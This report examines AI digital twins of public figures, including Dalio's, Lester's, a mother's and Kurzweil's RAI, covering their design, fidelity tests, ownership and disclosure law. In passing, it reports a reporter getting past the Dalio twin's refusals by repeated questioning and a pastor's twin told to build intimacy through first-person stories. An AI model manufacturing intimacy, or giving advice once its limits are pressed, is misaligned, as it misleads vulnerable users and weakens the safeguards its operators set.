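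The twin did better on whether AI shares were in a bubble, where its general view was close to Dalio's. It put the chance of a "meaningful correction" by the end of 2026 at 65% to 75%. Fortune doesn't trace these odds to anything Dalio had said, so the language model may have made them up. The twin also left out his argument from the previous week that investors shouldn't sell just because there is a bubble.

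In *Oninvest has been testing Ray Dalio's AI-clone for two weeks*, Krasnova complained that the twin stuck too closely to its source. She found it more like an "interactive encyclopedia" of Dalio's principles than an analyst. When she asked about a sudden fall in the gold price in early 2026, it talked about his favourite theory of "big cycles". It politely declined to give personalised financial advice.

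But she kept going, asked more than 70 questions about portfolios, and eventually got percentages. For a world in which the old financial rules no longer work, Digital Ray recommended 20% cash, 20% gold, 30% alternative assets such as real estate, 30% shares and 10% bitcoin, which adds up to 110%. Anyone can catch that error, but if the figures had added up to 100%, only Dalio could have known that he would never recommend them. The refusals were also easy to get around, although in Fortune's test the twin kept refusing to recommend individual stocks. Its instructions may have been stricter about naming companies than about dividing up someone's savings.

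Dalio advertised the twin as a way to learn what he thinks instead of "an average opinion". On debt, its answer was much closer to the average opinion. Later versions may have fixed this. IBTimes UK's *Ray Dalio's 'Digital Ray' AI Twin Thinks Like Him* quotes him on reviewing answers by hand, with helpers, "to see if it's what I would actually say". He has also invited followers to send questions about gold, so that he can answer them himself and train the twin on his answers.

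This is the most promising method any of the four men has described, because it extends the twin to questions Dalio hadn't already answered in print. He hasn't published a test of how well it works, which would require keeping some of his answers out of the training and checking whether the twin can predict them.

### Justin Lester's twin

Lester, the 37-year-old pastor of Friendship Baptist Church in Vallejo, California, built his twin gradually. AllSides' *From churches to chatbots* (2026) describes a 2024 chatbot that turned his sermons into lessons for small groups. Later, people who called the church at night could reach an AI with his voice, according to Manzhos's *Is AI harming or helping faith communities?* WORD FM's *California Pastor Takes Ministry into the AI Age* (2026) identifies Delphi.ai as the commercial platform that runs the full twin. The twin became widely known after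 The New York Times profiled Lester on 30 July 2026.

Bucar (2026) reports in *Can an AI pastor be a true spiritual guide?* that the material totals nearly two million words of sermons, books, text messages and emails. The private messages could improve fidelity a lot, since they show how Lester talks to one troubled person rather than to a full church. They may also reveal things about the people he wrote to.

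Lester wrote thousands of words of instructions as well. Levenstrong (2026) repeats several of them from the Times profile in *Your Congregation Does Not Need a Second You*. Lester told the twin to build credibility with first-person statements, validate people's feelings with phrases such as "that's so powerful", and finish with "a grace-filled mic drop". The twin tells strangers about Lester's suicide attempt as if it had lived through it. Levenstrong, a pastor himself, calls this manufacturing intimacy. The story is true, and Lester may well want people in despair to hear it, but it becomes misleading when software tells it in the first person.

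Lester was careful in other ways. He told the twin to avoid politics and to direct people to real medical help in a crisis. ABC7 San Francisco's *Vallejo pastor creates AI version of himself to help preach* (2026), a CNN report, adds that the twin will only discuss subjects Lester knows about. If someone mentions suicide or abuse, it tells them to call the pastor. The twin is busiest around eleven at night, and Lester introduced it to his congregation by saying, "If I'm asleep or traveling, you don't have to wait" (quoted from the Times in Rowell's *Indwelling of the Divine*). It may therefore tell people who urgently need help to call Lester while he is asleep.

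Lester reads his twin's transcripts every morning. One person, who was thinking of living as a woman, stayed up all night asking the twin whether that would rule out salvation. Lester said afterwards that it had answered exactly as he would have. This is one of the few reported cases in which the person being imitated has judged a twin's answers to a hard question, but it would be better evidence if he had written his own answers first. If he had disagreed with the twin, he could not have corrected it until the next morning, after the person had spent the night talking to it.

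CNN reporter Nick Watt asked the twin what Lester had meant in Sunday's sermon about giving other people credit. It thanked him for pressing the point, promised to "be real", and said it had been talking about giving credit to the people around you. The answer has a distinctive style, but the part CNN broadcast mostly repeats the question.

Lester told CNN that someone who had talked to his digital twin thought they had been talking to him. He said this "creeps me out" and that he keeps the video feature off for this reason, but would turn it on if the technology improved. The twin still uses his voice by phone, so callers could still mistake it for him.

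Other people know that the twin isn't Lester and prefer it. Lester once shook a young woman's hand after church and then saw her start chatting with his twin on the way to her car. The Federalist's *If You’re Using AI To Replace Christian Discipleship, You’re A Bad Pastor* (2026) treats this as a conversation she would otherwise have had with her pastor. Perhaps it was, but one of Lester's staff told CNN that she uses the twin for questions she is too embarrassed to ask him. If the young woman felt the same way, she might not have asked anyone without the twin.

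Levenstrong thinks that a person with a spiritual question needs to be known by somebody "who can be changed by knowing you", and that other members of the congregation can do this when the pastor is busy. On his view, even a perfect twin of Lester would be the wrong thing to offer. Bucar worries that a chatbot tells people what they want to hear. She borrows the word "mirror" from Claybon Lea, another Californian pastor who is building a twin, but she means that users see themselves in the chatbot. Lea meant that he saw himself, after watching the software answer in his own voice. The two uses are nearly opposite, because a twin that was really like Lester would sometimes tell people things they didn't want to hear.

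### How the designs differ

| | Reid AI | Digital Deepak | Digital Ray | Lester's twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main material | Books, speeches, podcasts | Books and videos | Principles, books, interviews | Sermons, books, private messages |
| Subjects | Mostly his books, work and technology | Almost anything | Life, work, markets; no stock tips | What Lester knows about; no politics |
| Form | Edited video | Text with audio | Text and voice | Text and phone calls |
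| Reported checks | Hoffman endorsed the 2024 video | None | Dalio and helpers review answers | Lester reads transcripts the next day |
| Access | Not open for conversation in 2025 | Public; no price given | Beta by sign-up; no price given | Public; no price given |

Limiting a twin's subject matter is the obvious way to reduce invented opinions, but it is hard to decide which subjects to exclude. Lester's twin is supposed to avoid politics, yet it discussed gender identity and salvation one night. Many Americans would consider those subjects political, but a pastor would consider them part of his job.

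Citations would help with a different kind of mistake, answers that contradict the person's own statements. The answers that reporters quote from Chopra's, Dalio's and Lester's twins give no sources. If Digital Ray had linked to Dalio's latest statement on debt beside its answer, the reporter would not have needed to bring the quotations herself, and a user who had never read Dalio could have seen the contradiction.

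Most of the builders apparently don't charge for conversations. One exception, according to Jones in *Conversations with Chatbot Jesus*, is Ron Carpenter, a megachurch pastor in San Jose who offers "1-on-1 personalized interactions" with a bot version of himself for $49 a month. A subscription pays for the computing, but it also gives the builder a reason to keep people talking to the bot when they should be talking to somebody else. Free access can still require users' time. Dalio, for example, asked for testers who would use his twin actively and provide feedback.

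A twin can also cause trouble by being accurate. In *Mom Who Travels For Work Builds AI Clone of Herself*, Landymore (2026) describes Sarah Baldeo, a cognitive neuroscientist who made a private twin of herself for her 15-year-old son. She gave it their text messages and a description of her values and the family rules. When he asked it how to persuade her to let him hang out at a coffee shop in Chicago, it began by telling him that she "very much values new experiences". Baldeo later felt that she had been "manipulated by my own reasoning". This may be a small sign that the twin represented her accurately, although the same argument would probably persuade many mothers.

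## RAI, from its announcement in July 2026 to December 2026

Praxis AI and Kurzweil Technologies introduced RAI over nine days in July 2026, with two press releases and two half-hour sessions at the Geneva summit. They named four pieces of software behind it and published one short statement by RAI. Most of the statement closely follows phrases that Kurzweil or the companies had used elsewhere. They did not say which language model generates RAI's answers, which texts it draws on, or whether anyone has compared its answers with Kurzweil's.

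### Nine days in July

On 2 July, in a release about the Human-First platform, Praxis AI also advertised its own session at the Geneva summit, "Foresight with a Heartbeat", scheduled for 2:30 to 3:00 p.m. on 9 July. Kurzweil Technologies published the joint announcement of RAI at 11 p.m. Eastern time on 6 July, which was 5 a.m. on 7 July in Geneva, where the summit opened that day. The companies scheduled RAI's debut for the summit's last afternoon, 10 July, during Kurzweil's talk "AI and the Next Decade of Human Progress" on the Center Stage from 4:00 to 4:30 p.m.

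Praxis AI and Kurzweil Technologies call their arrangement a "strategic joint venture". In a joint venture, companies share a project and usually its costs and profits, sometimes through a new company they both own. Clarke said Praxis AI's role was to develop the technology. Kurzweil Technologies presumably contributed Kurzweil's material, his name and his approval, though the companies don't describe the division of work in that much detail.

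The announcement's headline places RAI "on Center Stage at the United Nations AI for Good Global Summit". ITU, the UN's telecommunication agency, organises the summit, with more than 50 other UN bodies as partners and the Swiss government as co-convener. A speaking slot there does not imply UN endorsement, though the headline could be read that way. ITU also listed the singer John Legend, Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who warns that advanced AI could escape human control and whose expectations for the next 20 years are hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's.

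The list describes Kurzweil as an inventor, futurist and best-selling author. The organisers already knew his forecasts, since AI for Good had published a story on its website about his forecast for 2045. They probably invited him for his fame and ideas. Neither the list nor the story indicates that they had examined a digital twin.

Richardson (2026), in *AI for Good Summit in Geneva, Switzerland*, estimates that 4,000 people attended the summit and describes it as a chance for companies, academics and countries to show off their latest applications, robots and cars. The exhibits included a humanoid with realistic facial expressions and a robotic guide dog. Richardson mentions neither Kurzweil nor RAI, which means little because one visitor can't see everything at a four-day event.

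### The four components

In the joint announcement, the companies credit RAI to a "Human-First" approach, which requires the AI to preserve trusted human knowledge, model the relationships among ideas, maintain provenance, protect intellectual property, and let people keep supervising it as knowledge changes. These are sensible aims, but a well-run database could meet all five requirements without resembling any particular person. Only modelling the relationships among ideas has much to do with how a particular person thinks, and a component called the 3D Digital Brain seems to handle this.

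The makers say that the 3D Digital Brain "organizes knowledge as an interconnected intelligence architecture". Among known techniques, it probably most resembles a knowledge graph, a network in which each point is an idea, a person or an event and each line is a labelled relation between two of them. Sequoia Capital's *Delphi's Dara Ladjevardian* describes "adaptive temporal knowledge graphs" at Delphi, a competitor whose platform runs Justin Lester's twin. "Temporal" normally means that the graph also records when a statement was true, which would be useful for someone who revises his forecasts. Delphi, like Praxis AI, credits Kurzweil's theories. Its founder took his inspiration from *How to Create a Mind*, where Kurzweil describes the mind as a hierarchy of pattern recognisers.

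A search can separate Kurzweil's forecast for 2032 from his qualification about people who look after their health, as in the pension example. A graph could keep the two together by joining the forecast to those people with a line labelled "applies first to". Software that found the forecast could then follow the line to the qualification.

A person or a program has to draw the lines between ideas. A graph of 1,000 ideas with five lines meeting at each has 2,500 lines, because every line joins two ideas. Kurzweil could check them all in about 42 hours at a minute each. A language model could draw that many much faster and without him, but the graph would then partly reflect the model's interpretation of Kurzweil. The companies don't disclose who or what drew the connections in RAI, how many there are, or whether the component is a graph. They also don't explain "3D", which may only describe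 how the software displays the ideas on a screen.

The makers say the Agentic Bus "coordinates intelligent agents much like neural pathways coordinate thought". An agent here is a language model that has a task and tools, such as a search engine or a calculator, and can take several steps on its own. In computing, a bus is a shared channel through which components exchange messages. The Agentic Bus therefore sounds like orchestration software, which divides a request among several agents and combines the results. Praxis AI says on its Amazon listing that its platform coordinates models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting language models to outside data and tools.

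With the pension question, one agent might search the lectures while another works out that the woman will be 66 in 2032. A third could write the answer, and a fourth could check each sentence against the sources and flag "So I would wait until 70", which would be a valuable check. Several language models with different tendencies could also contribute to one answer, so RAI may use more than one model. Praxis AI hasn't disclosed how many agents RAI has or what they do. The comparison with neural pathways is no evidence that RAI resembles Kurzweil's brain, since ordinary companies also pass messages between specialists.

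PraxisShield, in the makers' words, "provides governance, transparency, and trust". It probably consists of rules and filters that check a question before it reaches the language model and an answer before it reaches the user, together with logs for administrators. The rules for RAI are undisclosed, which with Kurzweil matters most for health. He told an interviewer quoted by PC Gamer that he takes about 80 pills a day. In his Barcelona talk, transcribed on the web page *Ray Kurzweil*, he said that he has diabetes, wears an artificial pancreas and takes the cholesterol drug Repatha.

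If a healthy 50-year-old asks RAI what to take to stay well until 2032, a perfectly faithful answer might describe Kurzweil's own regimen, which at best suits a diabetic man in his late seventies. With a cautious guardrail, RAI would refer the user to a doctor. Its makers have to choose how much fidelity to give up for safety, and users who get the cautious answer should know whether the caution comes from Kurzweil or the company.

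The Praxis IP Vault "protects provenance and intellectual property while enabling trusted collaboration". In the release of 2 July, Praxis AI also called it "patented" and credited it with "advanced encryption and access-controlled governance". This sounds like an encrypted document store with permissions, which is a standard and useful product. Encryption protects the stored files from thieves, but the language model still has to receive readable passages, as it does in the professors' twins. Unless another rule limits how much RAI quotes, and the makers describe none, a patient user might get much of a book out of it by asking for a page at a time.

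It is unclear which patent they mean. ASU+GSV Summit credits Clarke with one US patent, for "gamification methods", meaning the use of points, badges and other game features in teaching. An awards entry about Clarke describes the patent's subject as improving the "Learning Experience in Gamification Platforms". Neither description suggests a system for protecting an author's documents, but a patent's legal claims can cover more than its title suggests, and Praxis AI may hold or license another patent. The companies' joint announcement four days later does not call the vault "patented". Even a patent on this exact system would show only that an examiner considered it new, not whether RAI answers like Kurzweil.

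Recording the source of an answer also doesn't correct mistakes in the source. According to the Barcelona transcript, Kurzweil said that a dollar bought 0.00007 calculations per second in 1939 and buys 0.00005 today, and called this a 75-quadrillion-fold increase. He can't have meant that, since the second number is smaller than the first. The program that transcribed the talk probably made a mistake. The companies haven't disclosed whether RAI used this transcript. If it did, RAI could tell someone that a dollar buys slightly less computing today than in 1939, and link accurately to the passage.

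### RAI's statement

The joint announcement includes one answer from RAI, to a question about what the milestone means "from its own perspective". RAI replied that AI isn't an alien invasion, introducing the point with "As Ray has often said". It also described itself as more than a search engine for Kurzweil's books, and ended its answer by talking about the expansion of human intelligence.

Kurzweil has indeed often said it. He used the same image to introduce his view of AI as a tool in the Council on Foreign Relations talk *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*, apparently from 2017 because the interviewer counts 12 years to 2029. He seems to have repeated it in Barcelona, although the transcript has him deny that AI is "a brain experiment from Mars". The table compares RAI's phrases with the closest matches in Kurzweil's talks and the companies' prose.

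| RAI's phrase | Closest match | Source of the match |
|---|---|---|
| "isn't an alien invasion" | "not an alien invasion of intelligent machines from Mars" | Kurzweil, at the Council on Foreign Relations |
| "an evolution from within us" | "coming from within human beings" | Kurzweil, in Barcelona |
| "the natural evolution of that idea" | "the next evolution of that journey" | The companies, same announcement |
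| "not simply a repository of past predictions" | "Rather than preserving only what Ray Kurzweil has written or said" | The companies, same announcement |
| "a continuation of the conversation" | "the natural continuation of a guiding principle" | The companies, same announcement |
| "We are merging with our technology" | "we're going to literally merge with this technology" | Kurzweil, at the Council on Foreign Relations |
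| "share our ideas, our reasoning, and our optimism with the future" | "carrying human expertise, wisdom, and intelligence forward" | The companies, same announcement |
| "not about replacing human intelligence" | "Rather than replacing human judgment" | The companies, same announcement |
| "expanding it millions-fold" | "multiply our intelligence many millions fold" | Kurzweil, on Lex Fridman's podcast, in *Ray Kurzweil* |

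RAI's phrases match Kurzweil's when it describes AI in general, but match the announcement's when it describes itself. Kurzweil had never explained what it is like to be RAI, so the twin had no sentence of his to work from and used marketing language instead. Its phrases may match the announcement's because a publicist edited the statement, because RAI had a draft of the announcement among its documents, or because the companies liked RAI's phrases and copied them.

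The statement makes one inference that isn't in Kurzweil's talks, presenting RAI itself as an example of his idea that AI comes from within humanity. The inference is fair but small. Almost any current language model could make it if given four of Kurzweil's lines and asked for a paragraph to mark the launch of his digital twin.

RAI's use of "we" is odder. When Kurzweil tells an audience that "we" will merge with technology, he is a human speaking to other humans, but RAI is the technology. It may have copied his sentence without adapting it to the new speaker. The wording may also reflect his view accurately, because he told the Barcelona audience that "AI is part of humanity", which would include RAI in the "we". One paragraph isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

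In the launch announcement, RAI also repeated Kurzweil's reassurance about AI without the warning he has given elsewhere. In an interview reported in TWiT's *Beyond AGI*, he said that "Threats of AI are real and serious, but it's not an alien invasion." At the Council on Foreign Relations, the line came up in a discussion of regulation, and he soon moved on to existential risks. When a moderator in Barcelona asked why he was so sure that a future superintelligence would not be hostile, he began, "Well, I am not totally optimistic." Kurzweil's own quotation in the announcement also left out existential risk, which is an awkward subject for a launch.

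The question was also a poor test of fidelity, because Kurzweil doesn't have RAI's perspective and nobody can check the answer against his. The companies would have shown more by printing RAI's answer to a new question beside an answer Kurzweil had written beforehand, provided they also disclosed how many questions they had tried.

### Paraphrase and reasoning

The claim that RAI preserves "how he thinks" is in the unsigned part of the announcement. Clarke comes close to it when he talks of preserving Kurzweil's "reasoning". Kurzweil is much more modest, calling RAI "another step along that journey" and hoping that Human-First AI will help people "ask bigger questions". This modesty fits his long-held view that even a perfect copy of him, a "You 2", would be somebody else.

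The companies write that RAI preserves more than what Kurzweil "has written or said", including the reasoning that connects his ideas. But any reasoning he explained in a book, a lecture or an interview for the project is something he wrote or said. An editor or a language model must have inferred the rest, and may have got it wrong. The companies may only mean that RAI stores connections as well as passages, which is plausible but much less than preserving how Kurzweil thinks.

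Kurzweil's most characteristic argument is easy to write down. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he recalled that halfway through the Human Genome Project, after seven years, scientists had collected 1% of the genome. Critics extended the straight line and concluded that the project would take 700 years. Kurzweil, who saw the amount doubling every year, thought the work was nearly finished, because seven doublings turn 1% into 128%. In general, if a share of s per cent doubles every year, the time left is

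years = log₂(100 / s)

A twin could apply Kurzweil's method to a case he has never discussed. Suppose robots make 3% of a city's deliveries after three years, and their share doubles annually. A straight-line projection would have robots making all the deliveries in another 97 years, and Kurzweil's method in just over five. A calculator can do the same arithmetic, so a correct answer can't show that RAI thinks like Kurzweil.

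Deciding what will keep doubling depends on Kurzweil's personal judgment. He told the same audience that his law applies to information technology, not to everything, and then predicted that clothing, food and buildings would become information technologies, largely because of 3D printers. A twin could use his words to argue that a nursing home bed will get cheaper every year, like computing, or more expensive, like most things that need a lot of human attention. Knowing his formula wouldn't help it choose the answer he would give.

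Kurzweil's real answers can be surprising even when he has just covered the subject. In Barcelona, he argued that solar power would dominate within a decade because the price of solar cells per watt had fallen 99.7% since 1975 and AI was finding new materials for them. A little later, the moderator asked about AI's fast-growing demand for energy. Kurzweil talked mainly about making AI use less energy, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek and the human brain as examples. Software that followed the connections between his ideas would probably have gone back to solar power, which would also have been in character.

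This suggests a test that would take no more of Kurzweil's time. The companies could remove the question periods of a dozen talks from RAI's documents, put the moderators' questions to RAI and compare its answers with Kurzweil's. The talks would need to be recent or unpublished, because the underlying language model may have been trained on transcripts of the others. This test would be weaker than one with new questions and sealed answers, since moderators tend to ask him similar things, but it would provide far better evidence than a paragraph in a press release.

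RAI also has to handle forecasts whose dates have passed. Kurzweil told the Council on Foreign Relations that people would be able to print clothing by the early 2020s, with plenty of free designs to download. In 2026 hardly anyone does this at home. Asked whether he was right, Kurzweil might say that the technology is late, argue that factories already print some shoes, or admit the mistake. He gave the talk years before the deadline, so it doesn't show which answer he would give. RAI could repeat the forecast accurately and still be unable to predict how he would defend it.

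RAI's published statement shows little more than competent paraphrase. RAI may be able to do more, since its makers could have much better unpublished answers from it.

### The price of a twin

Praxis AI charges a one-time fee of $7,500 on its Amazon listing to build a custom "Human-First Digital Twin", the name the companies also use for RAI. The fee covers taking in the person's knowledge, creating an avatar and a voice, adding the customer's branding and preparing the launch. It would pay for 50 hours of a consultant's work at $150 an hour, a plausible rate. One person would probably need longer than that just to read Kurzweil's main books closely, so software must do most of the organising of an ordinary customer's knowledge. Far more work may have gone into RAI, but the companies haven't disclosed what it cost.

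Customers pay for conversations separately, using credits that expire after 24 months. Bundles range from 9,000 credits for $1,000 to 500,000 for $41,500, so the price per credit falls from about 11 cents to 8 cents. The number of credits an answer uses depends on the model and features involved, so the listing doesn't include a simple price per question. If each answer used one credit, a twin that answered 2,000 questions a week, like the one in Praxis AI's social sciences class, would use 100,000 credits in 50 weeks. A bundle of that size costs $9,500, which is more than the price of building the twin.

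Praxis AI also reports that the platform processes over a billion tokens (words or parts of words) a month. That is around two million for each of the 500 implementations it claims. If one exchange takes 5,000 tokens, including the instructions and the retrieved passages, the average twin handles about 400 questions a month, or 13 a day. Kurzweil is famous enough that RAI could get 13 questions in its first minute, though the busier classes suggest that the platform can handle much more than the average.

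The listing has one customer review, from June 2026. The reviewer uses Pria to buy materials for a business, finds it more accurate than Google's Gemini and sees "no scope for improvement". Someone using it for this purpose has no reason to care whether a digital twin resembles the real person.

### What the companies have and haven't disclosed

| Subject | Disclosed | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
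| Language model | The platform can use models from several companies | Which model or models write RAI's answers |
| Method | The names and aims of four components | How they work, and whether anyone fine-tuned a model |
| Source texts | A general reference to his inventions, research and writing | A list of texts, and whether it includes private papers |
| Evaluation | One statement by RAI | Any comparison with Kurzweil's own answers |
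| Human oversight | A promise that it will be continuous | Who reviews RAI's answers, and how often |
| Public access | The debut scheduled for 10 July | Who may talk to RAI, from what date and at what price |
| Joint venture | The two partners | Ownership, investment, division of income and final control |

The companies mention four of Kurzweil's books in the announcement, but as milestones in his career, not as RAI's sources. Private material could change the twin a great deal. Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, a Romanian article on his forecasts, reports that he expects copies of people this decade to draw on the messages, photographs, videos and conversations those people leave online. A twin built with 30 years of his emails would have examples of him changing his mind, losing his temper and answering questions that no moderator would ask. One built only from his books would be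 closer to what Amy Kurzweil called his "official writing self".

Some of this secrecy is ordinary business. Praxis AI may not want competitors to know how its components work, and few private companies publish the terms of a joint venture. But the companies could publish a test of RAI's answers without revealing the language model, the documents or the code. The missing test is also the most important omission, because a good result would support their boldest claim however the software works. Kurzweil himself told the Council on Foreign Relations that open-source data and algorithms, which would reveal more than a test, are generally a good idea.

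Nobody outside the two companies appears to have published a test of RAI by December 2026. Anyone who tests it will have to establish which version they are using, because the makers promise to keep updating RAI as knowledge changes and may also have changed its language model since July, as Praxis AI once did with its professors' twins.

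## Ownership, disclosure and use after death

Kurzweil Technologies hopes that RAI will keep human wisdom in use "for generations to come". Kurzweil is 78, and the companies haven't disclosed who will control his twin after he dies. No single right covers the whole twin, because publishers may control the books, Kurzweil controls his name and voice, and Praxis AI runs the software. Since August 2026, EU law has required the makers of systems like RAI to tell people that they are talking to an AI. Laws on likeness mostly protect people from being copied without consent, so they give much less guidance on how others should run a willing author's twin after he dies.

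### Texts, likeness and software

Copyright protects Kurzweil's wording but not his ideas. Anyone may write a program that presents his case for a merger with machines by 2045, but a builder who copies whole books into a twin's database normally needs permission from the rights holder. Authors often license or transfer those rights to publishers, but Kurzweil's book contracts aren't public. Other people may also own parts of his record, such as news reports of his lectures, which usually belong to the reporter or the publication even where they quote him. In the US, copyright in his books lasts until 70 years after his death, so a twin's operator could still need permission decades after he dies.

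RAI's answers probably have weaker protection. The US Copyright Office refuses to register text that a machine composed without enough human authorship. A rival could perhaps collect thousands of RAI's answers and train an imitation on them. Praxis AI could forbid this in its terms of use, but those bind only people who accept them.

Kurzweil's right to his name, voice and likeness is separate from copyright, so he has it even if publishers hold the rights to all his books. In that case, Praxis AI would need his permission to use his voice and might also need the publishers' permission to use his books. Contracts, including the undisclosed terms of the joint venture, ought to settle who may update RAI, sell access to it or switch it off. In practice, whoever runs the servers can do any of these things before a dispute over permission is settled.

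| | Kurzweil dies | Praxis AI fails | A supplier withdraws the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright in the texts | Heirs inherit his share; publishers keep theirs | Owners keep it; Praxis AI's permission may end | No change |
| Name, voice and likeness | Heirs may inherit the right, depending on the state | Kurzweil keeps it; Praxis AI's permission may end | No change |
| Software and contracts | They continue if the agreements allow for his death | A buyer may run the platform or close it | Praxis AI has to connect another model |

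If Praxis AI failed, RAI could go offline within days. Kurzweil Technologies could hire another firm to rebuild it if the company had kept its own copies of the texts, the voice recordings and any links between ideas. The texts are ordinary files and easy to move, but links stored in Praxis AI's own format might be harder to move. A fine-tuned model may be stored on a supplier's computers under a licence that doesn't allow copying.

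Withdrawal of the language model could change RAI's opinions more than the other two events, although it looks harmless in the table. While Kurzweil is alive, he can check a replacement model's answers himself. He could also leave extra sealed answers with someone independent, who could use them to test replacement models after his death. The same answers could be used to test every model, as long as the builders never saw them.

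### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a conversational AI system to design it so that people know they are dealing with an AI. This duty began on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amended the Act but delayed only one Article 50 duty, which is to mark AI-generated text, sound and images in a way that software can detect. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), systems already on the market before August had until 2 December to comply with the marking duty, and both dates have now passed.

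Debuting in Geneva did not by itself bring RAI under the Act, because Switzerland isn't in the EU. A provider based in California or Massachusetts falls under the Act if it offers the system in the EU or if people there use its output, though unforeseeable or unauthorised use alone is not enough. If the companies opened RAI to the public in Paris, they would have to comply. They would also have to work out which of them is the provider, the one that puts the system on the market under its own name.

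Nobody has to tell users that they are dealing with an AI when this is obvious, but the European Commission limits this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". It accepts a coding assistant open only to professional developers, but rejects realistic avatars and human-sounding voices available to the general public because the users may include children and elderly people. A twin that speaks in Kurzweil's voice would be unlikely to qualify.

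One prominent notice before the first conversation is usually enough. The Commission expects reminders where the risk is greater, for example in health or financial advice, or where users may become emotionally attached. The system must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks. A line in the terms of use or a vague word such as "assistant" doesn't count. The label "digital twin" might not be clear enough either, because many people don't know the term. "You are talking to an AI, not to Ray Kurzweil" would be hard to misunderstand. On the telephone the notice must be spoken, which would help callers who might otherwise mistake a cloned voice like Justin Lester's for the man himself.

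Recorded video comes under a separate rule on deep fakes, which the Act defines as realistic AI-generated images, sound or video that could falsely appear authentic. This definition applies even if the person consented and the purpose is honest. One of the Commission's examples is a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating the staff. A company that published a video of RAI in the EU would therefore need to label it, even if Kurzweil had approved it. The same would apply to a realistic video of him published after his death.

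The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A small firm with a turnover of €10 million would risk at most €300,000. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

A narrower California rule, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to give notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. RAI might not qualify as a companion chatbot if people use it mainly to ask about forecasts.

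Users cannot learn from any of these notices whether Kurzweil would agree with an answer. In the pension example, the notice "You are talking to an AI" would be true, but the woman would still not know that the advice to wait until 70 had no source.

### Laws on likeness

California's main likeness statute for living people lets them sue anyone who knowingly uses their name, voice or likeness in products or advertising without consent. An author who agreed to a digital twin has no reason to sue unless the builder exceeds his consent. A companion statute gives heirs similar rights for 70 years after a person's death if the person's identity had commercial value at that time. A 2024 amendment, AB 1836, added digital replicas of the dead in films, other expressive audiovisual works and sound recordings. Anyone who makes or distributes such a replica without permission owes at least $10,000,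 with exceptions for uses such as parody, news and documentaries. It is unclear whether a live conversation with a chatbot counts as one of these works, though a recording of the conversation would much more clearly qualify.

Heirs don't always get these rights. In 2012 a US appeals court held that Marilyn Monroe's heirs had no such rights, because she was legally a resident of New York when she died and New York did not then recognise them after death. Where Kurzweil legally resides when he dies could therefore matter more than where Praxis AI has its office.

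Another Californian law, AB 2602, could matter more to professors than to Kurzweil, who presumably had a lawyer. It makes a contract term unenforceable if the term allows a digital replica to do work the person would otherwise have done in person, doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically, and was agreed without a lawyer or union negotiating for the person. A lecturer who signed a standard form allowing "any use" of a twin might therefore not be bound by that term.

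The NO FAKES Act would give every individual a national right to control the use of their voice and visual likeness in digital replicas, and to hold liable anyone who makes or distributes one without consent (Donaldson, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*). Its sponsors reintroduced it on 20 May 2026, the proposal's fourth appearance in about three years (Manatt, *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026, *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*), though three of the senators raised concerns about free speech (Cogent Strategies, *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*). The bill appears to have gone no further, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

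The bill would also protect willing subjects by capping licences for digital replicas at ten years, according to Ground News' *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*. A licence signed in 2026 would expire by 2036, nine years before Kurzweil's date for the singularity, and the builder would have to ask again. The limit is sensible because a person who agrees to a stiff avatar today may feel differently about a much more convincing one.

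Denmark's likeness bill, L 49, would ban publishing a realistic digital imitation of an identifiable person's appearance, voice or movements without consent, and the publisher would have to prove that consent, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Does Owning Your Own Face Need a Law?* The protection would last for 50 years after death and cover foreigners, so it would cover Kurzweil. The government introduced the bill on 8 October 2026. Parliament finished the first reading on 22 October and sent the bill to committee, and the government wants it to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to RTV Slon's *Danska želi zabraniti AI lažne snimke građana*. An earlier draft was due to take effect in July 2026, but an election came first.

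Kurzweil could also withdraw his consent for future publication, although a contract might complicate this. In Denmark, at least, that would give him something close to the power to shut the twin down while he was alive. After his death, his heirs would presumably decide. They might want the income from the twin, or might find it unbearable to hear, and either could lead them to decide differently from him.

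Denmark would include this right in its copyright law. COMMUNIA, an association that defends the public domain, supports the aim but considers copyright the wrong tool. Its *European Commission echoes concerns about Danish copyright proposal on deepfakes* (2026) reports that the Commission raised several of the same points in February. The objection has some merit, since copyright mainly exists so that people can trade works, and a face isn't a work. But the Danish approach has a practical advantage. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, notes that it would let people use the EU's existing procedures for removing illegal content from online platforms.

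Cyprus moved faster, adopting a similar law in March 2026 that requires express consent, according to Michael Kyprianou & Co. LLC's *Can Someone Digitally Copy Your Face And Voice?* (2026). Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles* reports that the law protects everyone, that the protection lasts 50 years after death, and that the law passed without public consultation or parliamentary debate. The European Parliament has since called for the EU to consider adding protection of likeness to its Charter of Fundamental Rights, in a non-binding resolution adopted on 12 November, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfake era puts likeness in legal spotlight*.

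| Law | Status in December 2026 | Author's twin made with consent | Text-only twin made without consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Applies since 2 August | Must identify itself as AI | Must identify itself as AI |
| California's likeness statutes | In force | Matter mainly if the builder exceeds the consent, or after death | Might apply if someone sells it under the author's name |
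| NO FAKES Act | Not passed | Would limit the length of the licence | Probably wouldn't apply |
| Denmark's L 49 | In committee | Would let the author withdraw consent | Probably wouldn't apply |
| Cyprus's 2026 law | Adopted | Requires express consent | Probably doesn't apply |

The last column shows a large gap in these laws, which protect a face, a voice and sometimes a name. A twin can imitate someone's opinions and prose without using their face or voice. The law therefore gives the least protection to how Kurzweil thinks, which is what RAI's makers most want to preserve.

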